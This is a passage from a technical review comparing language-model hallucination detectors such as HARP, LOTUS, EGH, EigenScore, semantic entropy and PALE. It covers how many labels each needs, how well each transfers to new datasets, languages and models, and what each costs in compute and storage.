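| TruthfulQA | 817 | 666 | about 500 |
| TriviaQA | 9,960 | 6,316 | 4,737 |
| TyDiQA | 440 | 302 | about 227 |

The exclusion follows from HARP's definition of hallucination, which covers only questions that the model has shown it can answer. There is also a practical argument for it, since all ten answers to an unknown question have the same label and so give the classifier no correct answer to compare with the wrong ones. On NQ-Open, nine in ten questions would be unknown. But the HARP paper applies its definition inconsistently, because its tests count every answer to an unknown question as a hallucination.

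The exclusion also removes from the training data the errors that sampling-based detectors miss. If all ten answers name Sydney as Australia's capital, the question counts as unknown and HARP never trains on it. HARP can then catch the error only if the hidden states for that answer resemble those for errors on other questions.

Finding the known questions also requires labels. The software had to label all 36,100 answers on NQ-Open to identify 360 known questions. Labeling that many answers by hand would be a very large job.

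### How few labels are enough

Sharma and colleagues trained LOTUS on between 5% and 50% of the usual training questions and kept the test questions fixed. The AUROCs (%) are below, with results on the same datasets for HARP and the best label-free detector:

| Detector and share of training questions | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TyDiQA | LLaMA, TruthfulQA | LLaMA, TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS, 5% | 77.1 | 74.1 | 81.6 | 68.5 |
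| LOTUS, 10% | 81.3 | 84.0 | 79.5 | 73.8 |
| LOTUS, 25% | 84.9 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 77.4 |
| LOTUS, 50% | 86.1 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 79.8 |
| LOTUS, 100% | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 82.5 |
| HARP, 100% | 77.5 | 79.9 | 79.6 | 75.0 |
| Best label-free detector | 65.4 | 72.9 | 69.4 | 62.8 |

For Qwen, 5% of the questions is about 25 from TruthfulQA or 11 from TyDiQA, with ten labelled answers each. With these, LOTUS beat the best label-free detector in all four settings, though only narrowly on TyDiQA with Qwen. With a quarter of the questions, it also beat a fully trained HARP in all four. The drop from 81.6% to 79.5% on TruthfulQA with LLaMA shows how much the score depends on which questions are in such a small sample.

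A detector's design affects how much data it needs, so it does not follow from these results that HARP or EGH would do well with so few labels. Lee and colleagues found that with up to 200 examples, a classifier restricted to three directions in the hidden states did better than one that used the whole state, but with 500 or more it did worse.

### Training without human labels

Several methods replace human labels with ones that take less work to obtain. HaloScope, by Du and colleagues, starts from a set of unlabelled answers, some correct and some hallucinated. It uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which their hidden states vary. It then scores each answer by how far its hidden state extends along those directions, treats high-scoring answers as provisional hallucinations, and trains a classifier on these provisional labels. The directions could just as easily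 reflect topic or length as truth, in which case the classifier would learn to detect topic or length.

In tests by Sharma and colleagues, HaloScope's AUROC averaged 64.9% over the eight settings, with a range of 51.5% to 74.2%, compared with averages of 61.4% for EigenScore and 59.4% for semantic entropy. HaloScope scored 7 to 23 points below HARP on new questions, so using unlabelled answers provided only a small part of the improvement HARP gets from labels.

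To train a semantic entropy probe, the developer samples several answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy, and fits the probe to predict from one answer's hidden states whether that entropy is high. Once trained, the probe needs no additional samples. Kossen and colleagues introduced the method in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) and reported that these probes carried over to new data better than probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct.

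The probes also learn semantic entropy's mistakes, because an error that the model repeats in every sample is labelled safe in the training data. Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 92.1% for a version of the method, but they tested it on answers that the datasets supplied. They say this setting rules out a direct comparison, so the score is poor evidence of how well probes trained on entropy work.

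PALE has a strong language model write the examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, prompted Claude to write truthful and hallucinated answers to each training question and filtered out the poor ones. A smaller open model then reads the examples. PALE summarises the hidden states of each group by their average and their spread along the group's five main directions. For a new answer with state *z*, the score compares its distance from the two groups:

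$$\delta = d_{\text{hal}}(z) - d_{\text{true}}(z)$$

The distances are Mahalanobis distances, which are measured in units of each group's own spread. Suppose the states were single numbers, and the truthful group had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the hallucinated group had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. An answer at 2 is two standard deviations from the truthful group but only one from the hallucinated group, so δ is −1. A low δ should therefore indicate hallucination. The paper's text has this the other way round, but the reported AUROCs are mostly well above 50%, so the software presumably uses the right sign.

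PALE beat HaloScope in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by 2.5 to 11.4 points. With Qwen-2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, for example, PALE scored 83.7% and HaloScope scored 73.4%. But simpler methods sometimes beat PALE. With the LLaMA model, asking the model to evaluate its own answer scored 81.8% on TruthfulQA against PALE's 73.2%, and lexical similarity scored 74.4% on CoQA against PALE's 57.9%.

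These tests used answers that the smaller models wrote themselves, so examples written by another model can help detect a model's own errors. In the pilot by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, a direction learned from supplied answers failed on the model's own answers. PALE uses more than one direction and different examples, and either difference could explain its better result. However, PALE draws on Claude's knowledge, and the tests do not compare it with simply asking Claude whether each answer is right.

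Weak supervision, the last of these approaches, uses software to label the model's own answers. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) describe a version in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*. LLaMA-2-7B answered questions from SQuAD 2.0, which supplies a passage and includes questions that the passage cannot answer. One set of labels came from a series of rules:

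1. If the answer contains a reference answer word for word, it counts as grounded.
2. Otherwise, it counts as grounded if a sentence encoder gives it a similarity of at least 0.72 to a reference.
3. If the question has no answer in the passage, only a refusal such as "not enough information" counts as grounded.

A second set of labels came from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which judged whether the passage supported each answer. The main experiments used Mistral's labels for training. On 5,000 held-out answers, the best of five probes had an AUROC of 85.8%, while the simplest, which averaged the hidden states over all layers and tokens, had 74.4%. Mistral probably also supplied the test labels, in which case these figures measure agreement with Mistral rather than with the truth, and a probe that learned Mistral's mistakes would score higher for repeating them. Salehmohamed and colleagues tested only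 one model on one dataset, and they suggest having human annotators check a sample of the answers on which the rules and Mistral disagree.

The methods therefore differ both in what they need at the start and in what a developer has to redo for a new model:

| Method | Source of training labels | Needs hidden states | Work for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGH | Labelled answers | Yes, from the model that reads the text | Retrain if the reader changes |
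| HARP | Comparison with reference answers | Yes | Generate and label new answers, then retrain |
| HaloScope | Provisional labels from unlabelled answers | Yes | Generate new answers, then retrain |
| Semantic entropy probes | Disagreement among sampled answers | Yes | Sample again, then retrain |
| PALE | Examples written to order by a strong model | Yes | Have the new model read the examples |
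| EigenScore, effective rank | None | Yes | Set a new threshold |
| Semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT, geometric volume | None | No | Set a new threshold |

### New datasets

Xiaomeng Hu and colleagues tested EGH's transfer once, by applying a classifier trained on HaluEval to biographical passages written by GPT-3. Its gain in PR-AUC over guessing was about 85% of the gain from a classifier trained on some of those passages, even though the task, the model that wrote the text and the source of the labels had all changed. This is the best evidence that EGH learned more than patterns specific to HaluEval. The result is modest, though, because GPT-3's token probabilities did as well without any training.

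Junjie Hu and colleagues trained HARP on one question set and tested it on others. They report that a detector trained on TriviaQA was nearly as accurate on NQ Open as one trained on NQ Open itself. Matching the NQ Open detector may be a low bar, because TriviaQA supplies many times more known questions for training, at least with Qwen. In the re-test by Sharma and colleagues, only about 280 of Qwen's roughly 33,400 test answers on NQ Open were correct, so a detector that flagged every answer would have been right 99% of the time. If the HARP paper uses "accuracy" in this literal sense, its result is very weak evidence that the detector carries over to new data. An AUROC would be more informative.

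Li and colleagues give a full grid for PALE with the LLaMA model (AUROC, %):

| Trained on | Tested on TruthfulQA | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on CoQA | Tested on TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 73.2 | 71.2 | 47.0 | 81.2 |
| TriviaQA | 72.3 | 80.2 | 55.2 | 81.0 |
| CoQA | 67.4 | 73.3 | 57.9 | 82.3 |
| TyDiQA | 67.0 | 74.1 | 51.2 | 85.3 |

The detectors average 74.2% when trained and tested on the same dataset and 68.6% when the datasets differ. On CoQA, detectors trained on other datasets performed close to chance, but the one trained on CoQA was not much better.

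In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined leading detectors based on internal states, along with linear probes and a random forest. Every method they analysed performed close to random on data unlike its training data.

Lee and colleagues offer a geometric reason why detectors carry over poorly between datasets. The mean-shift directions from their datasets were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.12. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would usually have a similarity within 0.03 of zero, so the datasets share a little. Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of hallucination affect the hidden states differently. Differences in subject and writing style between the datasets could also explain the low similarity.

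Detectors may also carry over poorly to new data because they rely on shortcuts. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) studies detectors that do well by using the question rather than the answer. For example, a detector that has learned to flag every answer about small American counties could not use that shortcut on questions about medicine.

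Shortcuts can also make transfer look better than it is. PALE's four datasets all involve question answering and use the same similarity rule to label answers. If that rule tends to mark long answers as hallucinations, a detector that learns to flag long answers will transfer well between the datasets. A harder test would change both the questions and the labelling method.

### New languages

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors transfer between languages in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* They translated factual questions about capitals, countries and official languages from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and added multiple-choice questions from an existing multilingual set. Four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters answered the questions. The detectors were ordinary probes on the models' internal data at the first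 token of the answer, not EGH or HARP.

On the questions about capitals, probes that used attention data averaged an AUROC of about 80% in English. In the other languages, the result depended heavily on the training data (AUROC, %, with the middle column calculated from the percentage drops in the paper):

| Test language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Trained on all five |
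|---|---|---|---|
| German | 74 | 62 | 72 |
| Hindi | 70 | 54 | 68 |
| Bengali | 71 | 56 | 71 |
| Urdu | 70 | 52 | 67 |

A probe trained only on English was barely better than guessing in Urdu. One trained on all five languages did almost as well as one trained on Urdu alone, so a developer can use a single detector for several languages if its training data includes each of them. Training only on English reduced performance less on the multiple-choice questions. For science questions in Bengali, the AUROC was 19% below the English level after training only on English and 17% below it after training on every language.

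When the probes were trained on the language they were tested in, their performance fell much less than the models' did. The models' accuracy on capitals fell from 77% in English to roughly 26% in Urdu. The probes also beat SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy in every language, but Datta and colleagues used a word-frequency version of SelfCheckGPT, one of its weaker variants. The probes may succeed partly by recognising hard questions, because at the first token the model has written almost none of its answer.

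### New models

LOTUS turns every answer into 896 numbers, whichever model wrote it, but the numbers mean different things in different models. To reuse a detector, Sharma and colleagues had both models read the same answers and fitted a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, that translates the new model's numbers into the old model's. This alignment step needs no labels. The AUROCs (%) on the new model were:

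| Old model → new model | Dataset | Trained on the new model | Transferred with alignment | Transferred without alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → LLaMA | TruthfulQA | 89.22 | 87.44 | 63.73 |
| Qwen → LLaMA | TyDiQA | 82.47 | 77.26 | 48.79 |
| LLaMA → Qwen | TruthfulQA | 87.76 | 82.94 | 58.05 |
| LLaMA → Qwen | TyDiQA | 87.82 | 81.79 | 44.36 |

Alignment brought the transferred detector within 1.8 to 6.0 points of one trained on the new model. Without alignment, the detector did about as well as guessing, or worse, on TyDiQA. The two models therefore seem to have similar signs of hallucination, up to a change of coordinates. The detector was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, so these results don't show that it would also work on new subjects.

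Reusing a detector saves the most work when people labeled the original training data. If a dataset has reference answers, labeling the new model's answers with software takes almost no work, so a developer might as well train a new detector.

### Labels for setting a threshold

Sampling-based detectors don't need retraining. A developer can compute semantic entropy for a new model, language or subject as long as the tool that groups answers by meaning also works in the new setting. The scores are enough to rank answers, so a team that can check 5% of them by hand can check the 5% with the highest scores.

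Even label-free detectors need labels to control their error rate. A developer who wants to flag no more than 10% of correct answers would usually collect answers known to be correct and set the threshold so that a tenth of them score above it. With 100 such answers, the true rate of false alarms could easily be anywhere from 4% to 16%. With 400, the range is 7% to 13%. LOTUS beat the label-free detectors after training on about 110 to 250 labelled answers from Qwen. In a fixed application, then, a developer with enough labels to set a threshold may also have enough to train a detector. The trained detector would need further labelled answers to set its threshold, because its scores on the training examples are misleadingly good.

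A threshold may also stop working when the model or the data changes. EigenScore depends on the length of a model's hidden states, so a threshold chosen for one model can be meaningless for another. Semantic entropy computed from counts has a fixed range, but the share of errors above a given value still varies with the model and the questions.

A fixed formula doesn't guarantee steady accuracy either. In the eight settings tested by Sharma and colleagues, semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 51.6% to 63.5% and EigenScore's from 47.6% to 71.3%. These figures may be too low, because the ten answers used to compute each score came from beam search. Semantic entropy relies on how often the model repeats an answer in independent draws, and beam search tends to return ten different wordings even when the model is almost certain of one.

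## What each kind of detector costs to run

A label-free detector saves the work of collecting training data, but if it compares sampled answers, it has to generate them for every question it checks. For a trained detector that reads one answer, most of the work is collecting data and training, which happen before the detector is used.

### The work for one 50-token answer

Suppose Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7.6 billion weights, answers a 20-token question in 50 tokens. Passing one token through the model takes roughly one multiplication per weight, so tokens are a convenient unit of work. Writing the answer costs 70 tokens, 20 for the question and 50 for the answer. Checking it adds roughly the following, with *K* = 10 for EigenScore and semantic entropy:

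| Detector | Extra tokens through the model | Steps that must run in sequence | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, using states saved during writing | 0 | 0 | Projection and small classifier |
| HARP, reading the answer afterwards | 70 | 1 | Projection and small classifier |
| EGH | 210 | 3 | Small classifier |
| EigenScore | 500 | 50 | Eigenvalues of a 10 × 10 matrix |
| Semantic entropy | 500 | 50 | 18 to 90 comparisons of meaning |

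Hu and colleagues describe HARP as efficient, which is consistent with the number of multiplications it needs. For each token, the projection takes about 918,000 multiplications (3,584 × 256) and the classifier about 264,000. The total for all 50 tokens is about 59 million, less than 1% of the computation needed to pass a single token through Qwen.

EGH's two forward passes cover 70 tokens each, because the second replaces the question with zeros instead of removing it. A backward pass that computes gradients only for the states takes about as much computation as a forward pass, which brings the total to about 210 tokens. The total is lower if the model wrote the answer itself, because it has already computed the states with the question. It is also lower if EGH takes its gradient at the state just before the unembedding matrix, because one matrix multiplication can then replace the backward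 pass. *Grad Detect*, which runs the answer only with the question, would need about 140 tokens.

EigenScore generates ten answers of 50 tokens each. The model can reuse its computation for the question across all ten, so the method adds only the 500 generated tokens, or 450 if the system shows the user one of the answers.

Semantic entropy uses the same ten answers but also groups them by meaning. In the method of Kuhn and colleagues, a smaller model compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions. That takes 18 judgements if all the answers agree and 90 if they all differ. Each judgement processes two answers and two copies of the question, or 140 tokens. If the smaller model has a twentieth of Qwen's weights, the comparisons take as much computation as running another 126 to 630 tokens through Qwen. When every answer differs, grouping can therefore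 take more computation than generating the answers.

EGH takes about two fifths of EigenScore's computation and an even smaller fraction of its waiting time, because it can process all the answer's tokens at once. EigenScore needs newly generated answers, and a model has to finish each token before it starts the next. Generating ten answers in parallel still takes 50 steps if the longest has 50 tokens.

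Generating several answers in parallel takes less time than generating them one after another. A graphics processor (GPU) generating a single answer spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and ten answers can share each fetch. Chen and colleagues note that generation time does not grow in proportion to the number of answers. The saving is smaller on a busy server, which already shares each fetch among many users.

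### How many samples EigenScore needs

The simplest way to reduce the compute EigenScore needs is to sample fewer answers. Chen and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 answers per question with LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions. AUROC rose until about 15 answers and then stayed roughly level. EigenScore beat lexical similarity and length-normalised entropy at every setting, and length-normalised entropy improved least with more answers.

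Probability helps explain why sampling more answers brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose a model gives a conflicting answer one time in ten. At least one such answer appears in 41% of batches of five, 65% of batches of ten, 79% of batches of 15 and 88% of batches of 20. Going from 5 to 15 answers nearly doubles the chance of seeing a conflict, but going from 20 to 40 adds only about ten percentage points and doubles the computation.

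Chen and colleagues recommend sampling 20 answers as the best compromise between accuracy and computation, although their main tests use ten and their results give little reason to go beyond 15. With 50-token answers, 15 samples require 750 tokens and 20 require 1,000. They compared sample counts on only one model and one dataset, so the best number may differ elsewhere. OpenHalDet uses five samples, and accuracy was still rising at that point in the comparison, which supports the view that the benchmark understates EigenScore's performance.

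### Measured times

Chen and colleagues timed the detectors on an NVIDIA A100 GPU with ten answers per question. Clipping the features and computing EigenScore took 0.06 seconds, which is negligible compared with the time needed to generate the answers. EigenScore took about as long as lexical similarity and length-normalised entropy, and about a tenth as long as SelfCheckGPT, which uses another model to compare the answers.

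Manakul and colleagues call SelfCheckGPT's most accurate variant "quite computationally heavy". Passages in their test set average eight sentences, so checking every sentence against twenty samples takes an average of 160 prompts per passage, in addition to generating the samples.

Sampling is even slower with larger models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran Llama-3.3-70B on a server with eight GPUs and found EigenScore the slowest of their baselines, at about six hours per dataset, or 43 seconds per item for a dataset of 500. They also estimate that SelfCheckGPT needs about ten minutes of GPU time per prompt, which seems too high. At that rate, the 4,133 items in their six datasets would take almost 690 GPU-hours, but they report that the full evaluation of a 70B model took at most 24 hours, or 192 GPU-hours. Perhaps they ran SelfCheckGPT on only part of the data.

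Detectors that read one answer were much faster in the same study:

| Detector | Time per answer, with the states already loaded | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | 89 ms | 108 MB |
| SAPLMA | 111 ms | 635 MB |
| HaloScope | 387 ms | 343 MB |
| DRIFT | 1,191 ms | 4,243 MB |

These times don't reliably indicate how long a well-built system would take. SAPLMA's classifier multiplies 8,192 numbers by fixed weights and adds the results, which takes a modern processor far less than a millisecond. The 111 ms probably includes other work, such as training or moving data.

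The study's figure of 9.6 ms per prompt for extracting the hidden states is probably too low for a live system. It almost exactly equals the 15.6 seconds listed for loading divided by the 1,634 answers in the TruthfulQA set, and one of the paper's captions describes it as loading from disk. The figure therefore seems to leave out the time the 70B model takes to compute the states.

These detectors can also run on a much smaller computer. Aiersilan tested three models on four datasets in four to eight hours on one 8 GB GPU, and most of that time went on sampling. The probes needed one forward pass per item, for up to 4,800 items, while EigenScore and the self-consistency measures together needed 15 generated answers per prompt.

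*LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) saves time by scoring a single answer from its hidden states, attention and token probabilities. It reported speedups of up to 45 and 450 times over other methods. The speedup depends on how many samples or outside documents the slower methods use.

### Long answers

Sampling becomes harder to justify as answers get longer. Drawing ten samples of a 500-token answer requires generating 5,000 tokens, and the detector can't score the answer until all ten are finished. A probe can score each token as the model generates it.

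*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses probes in this way to find invented names, dates and citations. The training labels come from checking these details by web search, and each label applies to particular tokens rather than the whole answer. According to the abstract published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the probes reached an AUROC of 90% on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 71% for semantic entropy.

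The probes took less compute than semantic entropy and were more accurate, but they were trained on labelled examples, which semantic entropy doesn't use. They were also linear, so the result doesn't show that HARP or EGH would do as well on long answers.

Asking the model whether its text is correct requires neither hidden states nor repeated sampling. This method has worked to some extent on short answers, but *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* reported AUROCs of only 58–68% on long ones. A long answer can mix many true details with a few false ones, which makes a single question about its correctness hard to answer.

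### Training and storage

A trained detector requires computation before it can check its first answer. To prepare HARP's training data, the model has to generate 8,170 answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions. EigenScore with *K* = 10 generates the same number when it checks 817 questions, so HARP's savings over EigenScore offset most of its initial computation after about 817 questions. Fitting HARP's small classifier adds little.

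Labelling answers by hand is likely to cost much more than the computing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best TruthfulQA results with 250 labelled answers. Checking that many at two minutes each would take a little over eight hours. A specialist who has to look up medical or legal sources might need several times as long. Sampling may be cheaper overall for a system that answers a few hundred questions and is then retired, but if a system answers thousands of similar questions a day, labelling soon saves more than it costs.

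Some trained detectors also need a lot of disk space. Sharma and colleagues report how much data three of them store for the ten answers to each TriviaQA question, 99,600 answers in all. The ranges cover Qwen and LLaMA:

| Detector | Stored data for TriviaQA |
|---|---|
| HARP | None |
| LOTUS | 28.6–32.7 GB |
| ACT-ViT, 20 token positions | 106–122 GB |
| ACT-ViT, 100 token positions (its default) | 532–608 GB |

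HARP recomputes the last layer's states whenever it needs them, which saves disk space but takes more computing time. On TriviaQA, ACT-ViT benefits somewhat from its extra data, beating LOTUS by 1.1 points with Qwen and 3.1 with LLaMA. But going from 20 to 100 token positions with Qwen took about five times the storage and raised AUROC by only 0.3 points on TruthfulQA and 1.2 on TyDiQA.

These requirements apply to research and training rather than daily use. LOTUS needs its large files to find a good compression, which then reduces each answer to 896 numbers. At two bytes per number, all 99,600 answers would fit in about 0.18 GB. A live detector can delete an answer's numbers once it has computed the score. With Qwen, compressing an answer takes about 10 million multiplications, roughly 0.1% of the computation needed to pass one token through the model.

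### Access to the model

Even a cheap detector is useless to a developer who can't obtain its input. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues sort detectors into three groups by the access they need:

- Black-box detectors use only text. They include SelfCheckGPT and lexical similarity, and the version of semantic entropy that counts answers also needs nothing more from the model.
- Grey-box detectors also use the probabilities of the tokens. Perplexity is the cheapest of these, because the model computes the probabilities anyway.
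- White-box detectors use internal data such as hidden states. EigenScore, HARP and EGH all belong here.

The detectors in the last group have different requirements. EigenScore needs one state per sampled answer. HARP needs the last layer's state for every token. It also needs the unembedding matrix, but only once. EGH as published also needs software that can compute gradients, and programs built only for fast text generation often can't.

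A company that runs a closed model can use any of these detectors on it. Its customers usually receive only text and perhaps some token probabilities. They can still use a black-box detector, but if they pay by the token, ten extra samples make the generated text about eleven times as expensive.

### Reading a closed model's answers with an open one

Customers without access to a closed model's internal data can run its answer through a smaller open model, as in EGH's main tests. Sriramanan and colleagues also use an auxiliary model in this case.

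The extra computation and memory required are small. Reading a 20-token question and a 50-token answer with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as passing seven tokens through a 70-billion-parameter one. The compressed weights of each model Aiersilan tested took up about 4.5 to 5.5 GB of memory.

However, the detector then measures the hidden states of the model reading the answer rather than the model that wrote it, so it depends on what the reading model learned in training unless a supplied document contains the evidence. The reading model also doesn't receive any instructions or reasoning that the closed model's provider keeps hidden, so an answer that makes sense in its full context may look unsupported.

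HARP's rationale doesn't apply when a second model reads the answer, because that model's last layer can't contain reasoning left over from the model that wrote the answer. HARP's classifier might still find a useful pattern, but the original tests and the re-test by Sharma and colleagues both used answers the model had written itself.

A reader model makes it possible to use EigenScore with a closed model, but the closed model still has to generate ten answers for the reader to turn into vectors. The score would then measure how far apart those vectors are, much as geometric volume does with vectors from a sentence encoder.
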